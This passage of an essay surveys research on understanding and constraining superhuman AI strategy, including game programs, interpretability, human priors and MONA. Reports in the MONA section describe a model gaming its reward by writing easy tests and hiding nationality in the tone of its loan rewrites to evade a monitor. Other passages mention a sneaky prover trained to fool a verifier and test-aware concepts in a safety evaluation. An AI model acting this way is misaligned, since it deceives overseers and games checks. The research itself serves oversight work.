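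In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a method for copying a network's strategy into a decision tree. The tree plays the game, the network chooses a move for each situation the tree encounters, and the program fits a new tree to those moves. The process then repeats. Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes lead to situations the network would never have reached.

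A small tree can't copy everything, so VIPER concentrates on the situations where mistakes are expensive. It gives situation $s$ the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the reward to expect from the network's own choice and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward to expect after action $a$. In the video game Pong, almost any paddle movement is fine while the ball is travelling away, so the weight is close to zero. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the wrong movement loses the point and the weight is high.

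For a simplified version of Pong, the researchers obtained a tree that they could prove would never lose. That is far more than anyone can prove about Leela. But Pong depends on a few quantities, such as the position and speed of the ball, and the researchers supplied those themselves. A tree for Go would need to branch on things like whether a group of stones is safe. Determining that may take a long calculation or another neural network, which would leave the reader with the same difficulty in understanding the system.

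The French company NukkAI tried to make a bridge program that was both very strong and readable. The program, NooK, combines explicit rules with machine learning, and NukkAI said NooK could explain its decisions. In March 2022, eight world champions played 80 sets of ten deals in Paris. NooK did better than the champions in 67 sets.

The match covered only part of bridge. It left out bidding, which is how partners tell each other about their cards and decide how many tricks to aim for. NooK and the champions played only as declarer, against computer defenders. The champions, who were used to human opponents, may have found those defenders harder to read than NooK did. So the result is good evidence of superhuman skill at playing declarer against computer defenders.

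The NooK match is weaker evidence about understanding. The organisers compared scores, which can't show whether NooK's explanations would help a champion predict its next card or play the next deal better. Applying Michie's test would have meant letting some players study the explanations before a second match.

### What language models can put into words

A language model represents much more than a chess network does, but it also has a vocabulary. The chess network Leela outputs only moves and evaluations, so if it used an idea that no player had named, researchers would have to find the idea and name it themselves. A language model has learned from text in which people named most of the things they think about, so researchers can try to translate its internal numbers into words.

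The method that Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed at Anthropic does this without the researchers having to guess the words first. They measured how a small change to the numbers in one layer affects the words the model is likely to produce, now or later. Averaging over a thousand texts removes most of what is peculiar to any one of them:

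$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers in layer $\ell$ at word $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's list at the same word or a later one. Multiplying a layer's numbers by $J_\ell$ and passing the result through the model's usual output step gives a ranking of words. The top-ranked words name concepts the model is ready to mention, even if it never does.

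In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The sentence contained no numbers. The method found "nine" in some of the model's layers and "seven" in later ones, matching the steps a person would take.

Gurnee and colleagues then changed these concepts to see whether this affected the model's answers. When they prompted the model to think of a sport, the concept "Soccer" appeared inside it just before it answered. They replaced that concept with "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". Across many trials with different categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

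People can read at least some of a general model's reasoning in ordinary words, but it is much less clear how much they are missing. The activity this method captures never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's numbers. Much of the rest seems to handle things like grammar rather than reasoning. When the readable part was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the readable part to planning a shopping trip and the rest to keeping one's balance.

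Some of the unreadable part still affects the answer. In another test, the model supplied an adjective where the next word of a passage had to be one, but the concept "adjective" appeared inside it only if the researchers had asked about parts of speech. Otherwise, the model followed the rule without the method showing it.

In its basic form, the method also finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. This seriously limits its use for understanding superhuman strategy, because the concepts people most need help with are those they have no word for. Such a concept might appear as an odd mixture of familiar words or not at all.

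A model trained on human text may not learn human concepts. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a language model one hundredth the size of GPT-3 already predicts the next word better than people do. Training on people's writing can therefore produce skills that the writers never had. McGrath and colleagues found human concepts inside AlphaZero, which learned through self-play. Both kinds of training can lead to concepts that people share, but human text has the advantage of also supplying their names.

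### What narrowness helps with

None of these studies compares a narrow system with an equally strong general one. The Sokoban network is easier to understand than Claude, but it is also much smaller and has an easier task. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, handled particular prompts. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that each of those explanations is valid only for its own prompt, while theirs is based on the Sokoban network's weights and applies to any level. This broader explanation was possible because the network had a single simple task and could therefore stay small.

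A narrow network may be somewhat easier to understand than a general one of the same size. Seet and colleagues describe how networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so that one neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. A network that covers fewer subjects may need to do this less. But the gain can be small. Leela plays only chess, and after several studies of its 109 million parameters, researchers still can't write down how it chooses a move. A stronger chess network might well be harder to understand than a weak language model.

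For learning the strategy, I would expect narrowness on its own to help hardly at all.

The endgame tables are as narrow as a system gets, and Roycroft still couldn't master two bishops against a knight. Human understanding depends on whether the task has a good strategy short enough to fit the human window. A general system could be the better teacher because it can answer a student's questions in words, but so far this is mostly a hope. Language models' explanations weren't good enough to teach people to find faults in circuits, and an explanation that sounds right may not describe what the model did.

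Narrowness helps much more clearly with limiting a strategy's effects. Thompson's table can only produce chess moves, and people can rely on that without understanding any of its wins. A developer who wants similar confidence in a language model has to look inside it or restrict what it can access. When Gurnee and colleagues looked inside a model during a safety test, they sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing those concepts could bring out harmful behaviour that the test had missed. The port's crane scheduler would have no such concepts to remove, provided its training data covered only containers.

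People still have to give a narrow system the right task. Thompson's calculation for the two bishops left out the 50-move rule, so if a player had followed it through a 66-move win, her opponent could have claimed a draw 16 moves before the end.

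## What it costs to require understandable strategies

Developers can influence which strategies a system learns. They can reward it for choosing moves that people would choose, for leaving a position that a weaker partner can handle, or for taking only steps whose purpose a supervisor can understand. Excluding strategies can't raise the highest reward the system can get. But higher reward in training doesn't always mean more success in use, and in some experiments the restricted system did better.

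### A price on unusual moves

One way to restrict a system is with a human prior, a model of how likely people are to choose each action. Developers can make one by training a network to imitate records of human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combine a prior with search by having the program maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

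Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the program chooses action $a$, $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would, and $u(a)$ is the action's value. The second sum is zero if the program chooses exactly as people do, and it grows as the two drift apart. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of drifting. The best solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose a player has three moves, and people rarely find the best one:

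| Move | Human probability | Value | Chosen at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Chosen at $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.70 | 0.50 | 64.7% | 0.3% |
| Less common | 0.29 | 0.52 | 32.8% | 1.0% |
| Surprising | 0.01 | 0.60 | 2.5% | 98.7% |

The surprising move is worth 0.10 more than the usual one. At $\lambda = 0.1$, that advantage multiplies the move's weight by $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, which is far too little to make up for people choosing it only 1% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is more than enough.

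The average value of the program's choice is 0.509 with the strong prior and 0.599 with the weak one. A program that always played the best move would get 0.600, so the strong prior lowers the average by 0.091 and the weak one by only 0.001. The weak prior has so little effect because it hardly restricts the program, which still plays the surprising move nearly every time.

The average loss is at most $\lambda \ln(1/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the probability that a human would play the best move. AlphaGo estimated this probability at 1 in 10,000 for its move 37, which gives a limit of about $9.2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the average loss from using a human prior would be at most about 0.009, and a program would still play such a move if it were worth only 0.02 more than the alternatives.

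How often people play a move is also only a rough proxy for whether they can understand it. Poker players almost never made bets as large as Libratus's, but a few lines of algebra explain them. People also play some common moves out of habit and can't explain them, and a prior favours their common mistakes along with their good ideas. The result depends on whose games the developers used, since a prior based on club players would discourage moves that any grandmaster could explain.

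Jacob and colleagues first tested human priors in chess and Go. For chess they used Maia, networks that imitate players of particular ratings on the site Lichess. The strongest version correctly predicted 53.2% of the moves of players rated about 1900. Adding a small search guided by Maia's suggestions raised this to 54.3%, and a similar change in Go raised accuracy in predicting professionals' moves from 57.8% to 58.5%. The search also made the programs much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90% of their games against the imitation networks without search while still predicting people better. When the researchers gave too little weight to human moves, the programs predicted people less accurately than the networks alone.

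Strong players look ahead, so an imitator that looks ahead a little becomes both stronger and more like them. A superhuman program might still get weaker if it adopted a human prior. Jacob and colleagues compared the improved programs with networks that tend to play worse than the strong players they imitate, and they didn't test the improved programs against people.

### Diplomacy

Human priors have helped most in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player who controls 18 wins. Everyone gives orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need allies even though only one can win. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

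If nobody wins outright, each player scores the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. A player with ten centres would score 34% if three others had eight each. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. It did much worse in the seven-player game, where a single DORA scored a below-average 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. A single SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored only 1.1%.

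DORA evidently played well alongside players who shared its habits. A support order works only if it exactly matches the ally's move. Suppose two allies could break through an enemy's line equally well in the north or the south. If everyone else has learned to go north, a player who goes south attacks alone and fails. Self-play settles on some set of habits like this, but they need not be the human ones. Even two DORAs from separate training runs did badly against each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2% when each played alone against six copies of the other.

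The two-player game doesn't have this problem because there are no allies. A program with a sound strategy there is safe whatever the opponent does.

Jacob and colleagues added a human prior to a Diplomacy program's search for moves. With a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$ on the prior, the program predicted human orders about as well as a pure imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. At $\lambda = 0.001$, it did about 5% better than searches without a prior and also predicted people better. Its lead was less convincing when eight different programs played in mixed groups. It averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a similar program without the prior, and the gap could be due to chance.

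A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues built the prior into self-play as well (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). They trained two versions of a program called Diplodocus and entered them in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. The ranks below are among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and each margin is one standard error.

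| Program | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human prior | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker human prior | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against imitations of people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human games | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The gap between DORA and the Diplodocus programs is probably real, but the gap between the Diplodocus programs and BRBot could easily be due to chance. Bakhtin and colleagues also warn that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

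Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. One called DORA's opening as Russia "bonkers" and noticed that in another game DORA kept playing as if Russia wouldn't attack. The reviewer wrote that it didn't seem to allow for people being vindictive. DORA had only played against itself, so it had no chance to learn how people hold grudges.

Keeping close to human conventions during training raised performance among human players, but the program didn't have to restrict its own moves much to benefit. After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its moves with $\lambda = 0.0001$, a very weak pull toward human play, while assuming that the other players might have values up to 0.1. Much of the gain may therefore have come from predicting people correctly, although Diplodocus did pick from up to 30 candidate moves suggested by a network that had trained with the prior.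 One expert found Diplodocus-Low very human-like but said it made some plays that were stronger than a person's and that nobody would expect a person to make.

In the full game of Diplomacy, players also negotiate in conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a program trained only by self-play would almost certainly not learn to do this in English. Cicero, which Meta presented in *Science* in 2022, combined a language model trained on human games with planning that used a human prior. Its developers reported that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

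### Chess for a weaker partner

Chess players often copy a move from an engine and then find that they don't know how to continue. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tried to build strong chess programs that a weaker player could take over from at any point. They call a move interpretable if the weaker player can follow it up effectively. This test is practical but limited, because the weaker player doesn't have to know why the move was good.

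The study used two team versions of chess. In the first, each side has a strong player and a weak one, and a fair coin decides before every move which of them plays it. The partners can't consult each other. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong player names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain, he often picks a worse move because it suits his partner better.

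The weak player was the version of Maia that imitates people rated about 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess. The strong player on the opposing team was Leela. The researchers built three kinds of partner to compete with it:

- **Tree** searches ahead using only Maia's own judgements of moves and positions.
- **Expector** uses models of the players to work out what is likely to happen over the next two moves, and chooses the option with the best average result.
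- **Attuned** is a copy of Leela that received further training in team games with Maia.

Suppose one move gives the team an 80% chance of winning if the strong player moves next, but only 40% if the weak one does. Another move gives 70% and 64%. Leela would choose the first, because it evaluates moves as if it will play every later move itself. If a fair coin decides who moves next, the team's average chance of winning is 60% with the first move and 67% with the second, so Expector would choose the second.

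All three beat Leela in both team games. Expector did best in the coin game, where its team scored 66.5%, and Tree did best as the brain, with about 60%. In ordinary chess against Leela, without teammates, the same Expector scored 14.0% and Tree scored 0.5%.

In the coin games, Expector's advantage came from its partner's better moves. Expector's own moves reduced its team's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. But its partner's moves reduced them by an average of 3.37 points, 0.84 less than the 4.21 for Leela's partner.

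Some of that difference came from setting traps. Expector was good at leaving the opposing team's weak player in positions where a mistake was likely, which made its own partner look better by comparison. In hand and brain, Tree's choices made its partner play slightly worse than if left alone, but the opponents made bigger mistakes in reply. A team's score therefore reflects both how easily a partner can follow a move and how badly the move confuses the opponents.

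The training also didn't carry over to every weak player. Hamade and colleagues tried Expector with models of 23 particular people, but it still used a general Maia model to predict their moves. Its median score fell to 53.3%, although it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. They also made a version of Stockfish as weak as Maia. Programs designed for one of these partners lost when paired with the other, because the two partners, though equally weak, made different kinds of moves. The researchers didn't test the programs with human partners, so it is unknown how well people would have followed them.

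### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

A human prior favors steps that people would choose. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind, instead favors steps that an overseer can tell in advance will be useful (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

Because ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards, a system can learn a plan whose early steps make no sense to anyone. MONA leaves those rewards out and trains the system to choose the action that maximises

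$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

The first term is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The second is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens, of how much the action will help later. The system can still learn long plans, but training favours a preparatory step only if the overseer approves of it or it earns immediate reward.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming task and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct test cases and another if its program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, sometimes with the same right answer for every test in a set. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on high-quality tests it hadn't seen.

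In another test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. For example, one applicant was a teacher who earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. The rewrite made her finances sound healthy when she was Welsh, but included a warning that she had almost nothing left over when she was English, with every other detail the same.

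The researchers confirmed this by changing the nationalities in the applications, which greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but didn't affect MONA's. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty may not explain the secrecy, because the model still used tone in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions.

MONA earned less reward than ordinary training in both tests, which was an improvement because the extra reward came from doing something the designers didn't want. But Farquhar and colleagues built each test around a bad strategy that ordinary training would find, so the tests don't measure how much MONA would lose when the surprising strategy is a good one. They expect a loss in that case, and say that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way because people didn't foresee its value. They therefore didn't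 recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

The loss also depends on how well the overseer can see ahead. In a simple grid world, the system had to push one box into a hole, but it could earn more by blocking a camera with a box and then pushing in two. When the overseer had good foresight, a system trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped. A system that looked only one step ahead did the task less reliably as the overseer's estimates became less accurate. Letting it learn from rewards a few steps later helped, but with too many steps it learned to block the camera.

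Showing the overseer what happens next could improve those estimates, but it would defeat the purpose. When approval in the loan test depended on the decisions of a second, fixed model, the first model learned to use its tone to influence the second. MONA's overseer can spend months on research before approving a step, or ask the system to justify it, but can't try the step and see how it turns out. That is a heavy restriction in fields where trying things is the only way to learn.

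### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) aimed for a different sense of understanding. They wanted people to be able to check a model's solution, whether or not it described how the model had found it.

The researchers, at OpenAI, worked with school mathematics problems whose answers they knew. When they trained a language model only to get the answers right, it became very accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge. They then trained a second model alongside it in repeated rounds:

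1. A small model, the verifier, learns to estimate whether a solution is correct, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The large model, the prover, gets a problem and one of two roles. A helpful prover earns the most for a correct solution that convinces the verifier. A sneaky prover earns the most for a wrong solution that convinces it.
3. The new solutions, good and bad, become training material for the next verifier.

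The sneaky role keeps the verifier from accepting answers just because they look tidy. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate.

The final prover was more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the model trained only on answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this second difference a "legibility tax". Accuracy was still rising in the later rounds, so too little training may explain some of it.

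The results on how well people judged the solutions are harder to interpret. As training went on, people became more accurate about the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate about the sneaky prover's. Kirchner and colleagues conclude that training a large model to be clear to a small one also makes it clearer to people, but the same pattern would appear if all the solutions had simply become more convincing. For example, if people accepted 60% of all solutions at first and 80% later, their accuracy would rise from 60% to 80% on correct solutions and fall from 40% to 20% on wrong ones, even though they were no better at telling the two apart.

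The method also needs known answers to reward the prover and train the verifier. These are easy to get for school mathematics but not for a business strategy whose results will take twenty years to appear.

### Whether accuracy and clarity have to conflict

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people accept this kind of trade too readily. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that developers in fields such as medicine and criminal justice should build readable models from the start, instead of building unreadable ones and then trying to explain them. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require an unreadable model, and that developers should aim for a readable one that is just as accurate, but that most don't try.

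Her view is plausible when many different models do about equally well. In the earlier example, people could understand 100 of 1,000 possible strategies. If 30 of the 1,000 are nearly as good as the best, there is about a 96% chance that people can understand at least one. If only three come close, the chance falls to about 27%.

A short list of rules may predict people's behavior about as well as a huge network, because that behavior often depends on facts available to neither. Whether a defendant will miss a court date, for example, depends on illnesses, late buses and arguments that no court record contains. Chess has no such limit, so a slightly better evaluation of positions helps on every move, and a strong opponent will exploit small errors.

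Several experiments found a conflict between understandability and performance. Kirchner and colleagues' clearest prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, and DeepSeek's reward for consistent language slightly lowered its model's performance. All of Hamade and colleagues' programs were much weaker than Leela at ordinary chess. But NooK beat world champions at part of bridge while using explicit rules.

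None of the failures quite refutes Rudin, because she wants models whose mechanism people can read. Kirchner and colleagues' prover writes clearer solutions, but its network is as unreadable as before. Failing to find a clear and equally strong system also doesn't prove that none exists. But with each failure, the claim that one exists needs more support, and nobody has yet produced a readable program that plays a game like Go as well as the best networks.

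### When the cost is negative, small or large

Suppose a port can use one of two crane schedules. The strange one saves ten hours a week if the crews carry it out correctly but loses fifteen if they misread it. The plain one always saves six. If the crews get the strange schedule right with probability $p$, it is better only when

$$10p - 15(1-p) > 6,$$

that is, when $p$ is above 0.84. Below that, requiring a schedule that the crews can follow costs less than nothing. If the port replaces the crews with machines that never misread an order, the same requirement costs four hours a week.

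Requiring understandable strategies can help in Diplomacy and team chess, as with the port and its crews, because a plan works only if other players do their part. It can also help when the reward is wrong, as with the model that wrote easy tests for itself, because people lose only a higher score that they had no reason to want.

Requiring understandable strategies should reduce performance only slightly when the reward is right and many strategies are nearly as good as the best. The reduction should also be small when people can restate most of a strange strategy simply, as with a few bluffing rules for poker. A drop of one percentage point may not matter for homework help, but a trading firm that accepts it could lose all its business to a rival that doesn't.

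Requiring understandable strategies greatly reduces performance only when the reward is correct, the system can act without human partners, and there is a rare strategy much better than anything people can follow. Competitive chess between machines meets these conditions. A search for new drugs might too, although researchers can usually test a compound before anyone relies on it.

The performance lost by requiring understandable strategies can also shrink as people learn. An overseer trained in Go as it was played in 2015 would probably have rated move 37 poorly, and a program trained with MONA would have learned to avoid it, but a professional today might approve it.

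## Can a narrow system be superhuman at real-world strategy?

AlphaZero, Libratus and Ataraxos can each beat the best people at a game, and none of them can do much else. If developers could build similar systems for business, diplomacy and war, nobody would need a general system to get superhuman strategy. Whether developers can build them depends on how much those fields resemble the games these systems play.

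An airline deciding whether to open a route that a rival already flies has to estimate how many tickets it would sell, guess whether the rival will cut its fares, persuade an airport to give it landing slots, and decide how much money it is willing to lose in the first two years. People use the word "strategy" for both this and chess, but a machine would have to learn them in very different ways.

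### How games differ from strategy among people

| | Chess or Go | Opening an air route |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Complete and public | Partly unknown, and some players can change them |
| Reward | Win, draw or loss | Profit, growth and safety, with no agreed weights |
| Practice | Millions of simulated games | A few dozen real cases, each lasting years |
| Options | The legal moves | Anything the airline can think of, including buying the rival |
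| Other people | One opponent with the opposite goal | Passengers, regulators, unions and rivals, each with their own goals |

Self-play depends heavily on practice that takes little time and money, and on an exact reward. AlphaGo Zero's longer training run included 29 million games, and the rules of Go determined the winner of each one. An airline might open thirty routes a year and wait two years to learn whether each was profitable. By then the price of fuel has changed, so even a good result may have been luck.

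Programmers could write a simulated airline market and train a system in it. The system would probably become superhuman at the simulation. But if the programmers had assumed that rivals always cut their fares by 10%, it would learn to exploit that assumption, much as the boat in CoastRunners exploited its targets. It would also never propose buying a rival unless the simulation included that option.

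Allen and McDonald (2026) make a similar comparison in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* They say that chess, Go and the video game StarCraft II are complex and involve decisions over many periods and moves that players can't take back. They find that feedback in these games is only partly delayed or noisy, and that players don't face the uncertainty of a situation without precedent. Hidden information is less of an obstacle than it may seem, since Ataraxos learned to bluff at Stratego with training that cost a few thousand dollars.

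The need to model particular people is a bigger obstacle. Unlike a poker program, the airline can't rely on a strategy that is safe against any opponent, because its rival may fight for the route out of pride and lose money doing it. A system trained only against copies of itself can do poorly among humans, as DORA did in Diplomacy.

### What "strategically superhuman" would mean

The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* tries to define the level of strategic skill at which people should start to worry. It calls an agent strategically superhuman if it is "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". The relevant skills are those of the best chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They include predicting and persuading people, forming coalitions, and making plans that span several years and can adapt to events.

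The post favors this threshold over "AGI" because an agent could be dangerous without being good at everything. For example, an agent that couldn't solve a Rubik's cube could pay someone to do it.

The definition is hard to place on Morris and colleagues' grid of performance and generality. The performance levels rise from "emerging" through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", but the only categories for generality are narrow and general. A strategically superhuman agent would be at the top performance level, but it is unclear whether it would count as narrow or general. It might be bad at a great many tasks, yet the skills it needs cover a lot of what people do. According to the post, strategic skill is no more a single capability than intelligence is.

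A commenter under the post also points out that the best groups of humans will be using AI too, so the standard will keep rising and agents might never pass it, however powerful they become. The author accepts that the standard will rise but expects AI agents to be able to copy most of the improvements, with brain implants as an exception.

Another commenter doubts that humanity has lost if a small agent on a laptop, with little money, has bad goals and no limits on its abilities. The author replies that the definition covers what an agent can do in its actual situation, so an agent without resources doesn't qualify. That answers the objection, but it means the threshold measures power as well as skill. The same program might be strategically superhuman with ten billion dollars and harmless with ten thousand. To compare a narrow system's strategic skill with people's, researchers would have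 to give both sides the same resources, and no standard test does this for real-world strategy.

### Whether narrow training is enough

Ngo doubts that developers could train a narrow AI to act as a chief executive, because there are too few examples to learn from. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found another obstacle, which can remain even with unlimited examples.

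They gave small neural networks an artificial task. Each example is a row of 64 random zeros and ones, together with four switches. Each switch has its own fixed group of four positions in the row, which the network isn't told. When one switch is on, the network has to say whether its group contains an odd or an even number of ones. When all four are on, it has to do this for all sixteen positions together:

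$$y = (x_{i_1} + x_{i_2} + \dots + x_{i_{16}}) \bmod 2.$$

The combined task is hard because the learner can't tell when it is getting closer. A learner that has found fifteen of the sixteen positions is still right only half the time, since the last position can always reverse the answer. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

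Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. They trained another 40 on an equal mixture of the combined task and the four simpler tasks, and 27 of these learned the combined task, typically within 200 million examples.

The simpler tasks probably work as stepping stones. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the answers for the four groups, then

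$$y = (p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4) \bmod 2,$$

so a network that already computes the four answers has only four numbers left to combine. The successful networks had two hidden layers, which let them compute the four answers in one layer and combine them in the next. With a single hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the task, and they took much longer.

By analogy, a system might fail to learn to run an airline from examples of running airlines alone, but succeed if it also practised pricing, staffing and negotiation. This is a reason to train on more than the final task, but not on everything, because each simpler task was part of the combined one. Straka's Generals.io program got past a similar obstacle by starting with practice games in which the two bases were close together, and it stayed completely narrow.

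Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't have to learn from a huge collection of text. They also write that the most competent AI systems in any domain today are general ones. That may be true of their examples, mathematics and programming, but it is not true of chess.

If a skill does require broad training, developers could train a general network and then cut it down. They might prune it, which means removing parts of the network and usually training the rest a little more. Or they might use distillation, in which a new, smaller network learns to copy the large one's outputs. Michaud and colleagues compared these methods on two more realistic tasks:

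- **Handwritten digits.** The networks had to recognise even digits with 97% accuracy. For a given size, pruned networks generally needed fewer examples than distilled networks or ones trained from scratch, and only pruning worked reliably with fewer than 25 neurons.
- **Python code.** The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to predict Python code. This took far less data than distilling a model of the same size or training one from scratch, although they call the finding tentative.

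Pruning was less reliable at removing unwanted skills. In networks that had learned two families of switch tasks, the researchers often couldn't fully remove one family while keeping the other, because the same neurons served both. Further training with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero solved this in one of these small networks.

In the language model, removing random parts worked about as well, after retraining, as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. So the researchers found no separate set of Python neurons to keep. They also didn't test what else the pruned model could still do, which matters a lot to anyone who wants a narrow system for its limited knowledge.

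Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or gets its strength from one unified method that it applies to everything. If it is a collection of skills, developers should be able to extract the ones they want and get a strong narrow system. If it relies on one method, a narrow system of equal strength may be hard to build.

### General models as forecasters and advisers

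The alternative to a narrow strategist is a general language model, which can forecast events, advise a person who then decides, or act on its own. The evidence on how good current models are at strategy is strongest for forecasting.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper, describes a forecasting tournament held in autumn 2025 on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Nineteen language models read anonymous 500-word summaries of the projects, two at a time, and predicted which of the two would raise more. Funding was still open, so no model could have seen the results in its training data.

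The researchers also recruited 346 managers, who compared a few pairs each, and three investors with MBA training, who ranked all 30 projects by hand while on camera. The researchers measured how well each predicted ranking matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what guessing would give.

| Forecaster | Match with the real ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
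| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

*Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?*, a summary from NYU Stern, one researcher's business school, says the best human was right about 60% of the time. The paper's results give 67%, which is more plausible because a correlation of 0.45 usually means that about 65% of pairs are in the right order.

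The best model's lead over the best investor could be partly luck. If there were no real difference between them, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Picking the top scorers afterwards also favors the models, because there were 19 models to pick from and only three investors, though most versions of GPT-5 scored nearly as well as Gemini. The managers' low score is weak evidence about the wisdom of crowds, because most pairs were judged by only two managers.

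Still, this is good evidence that general models can judge a business idea at least as well as experienced people. But judging ideas is only part of strategy. A researcher's prediction doesn't change how much a Kickstarter project raises, while an airline's rival will react to what the airline does.

A better forecast doesn't necessarily make a better adviser. Csaszar and colleagues found that combining human and model rankings did no better than the best model alone. Allen and McDonald describe an older experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which 758 consultants worked on business tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made their work faster and better on many tasks. On a harder case that required them to interpret messy information about one company, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation. Judges nonetheless gave their written recommendations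 higher marks, which suggests that the model can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Newer models might give better advice than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

### General models as players

To see how models manage a business over time, Allen and McDonald had them play Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery company for eight simulated years and divides its research budget between an established technology, which initially earns about 80% of revenue, and an unproven new one. Players usually do best if they keep the old business profitable while investing early in the new one. The researchers changed all the names in the game so that models couldn't recall published advice about it.

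Each run's score was the average of profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average of 249 MBA students, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest. Stronger general models released later in 2025, including GPT-5, scored below the students. These later models cut research on the new technology and concentrated on the old business.

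However, whether GPT-5 played badly depends on the goal. It earned high profits, and an owner who wanted only eight profitable years might have been pleased. When the researchers told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 did slightly better, while o3-mini overspent and often lost its job. A business strategist often has to work out what the owner wants, which a chess program never has to do. The comparison with students is also imperfect, since they had taken a course on this kind of dilemma and played without supervision.

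A narrow system could probably beat all of these players. The simulation behaves the same way every time, with a downturn in the old business around year four, so a system that replayed it a million times would learn precisely when to switch. That knowledge would be useless to a real battery company, which can't replay its own market.

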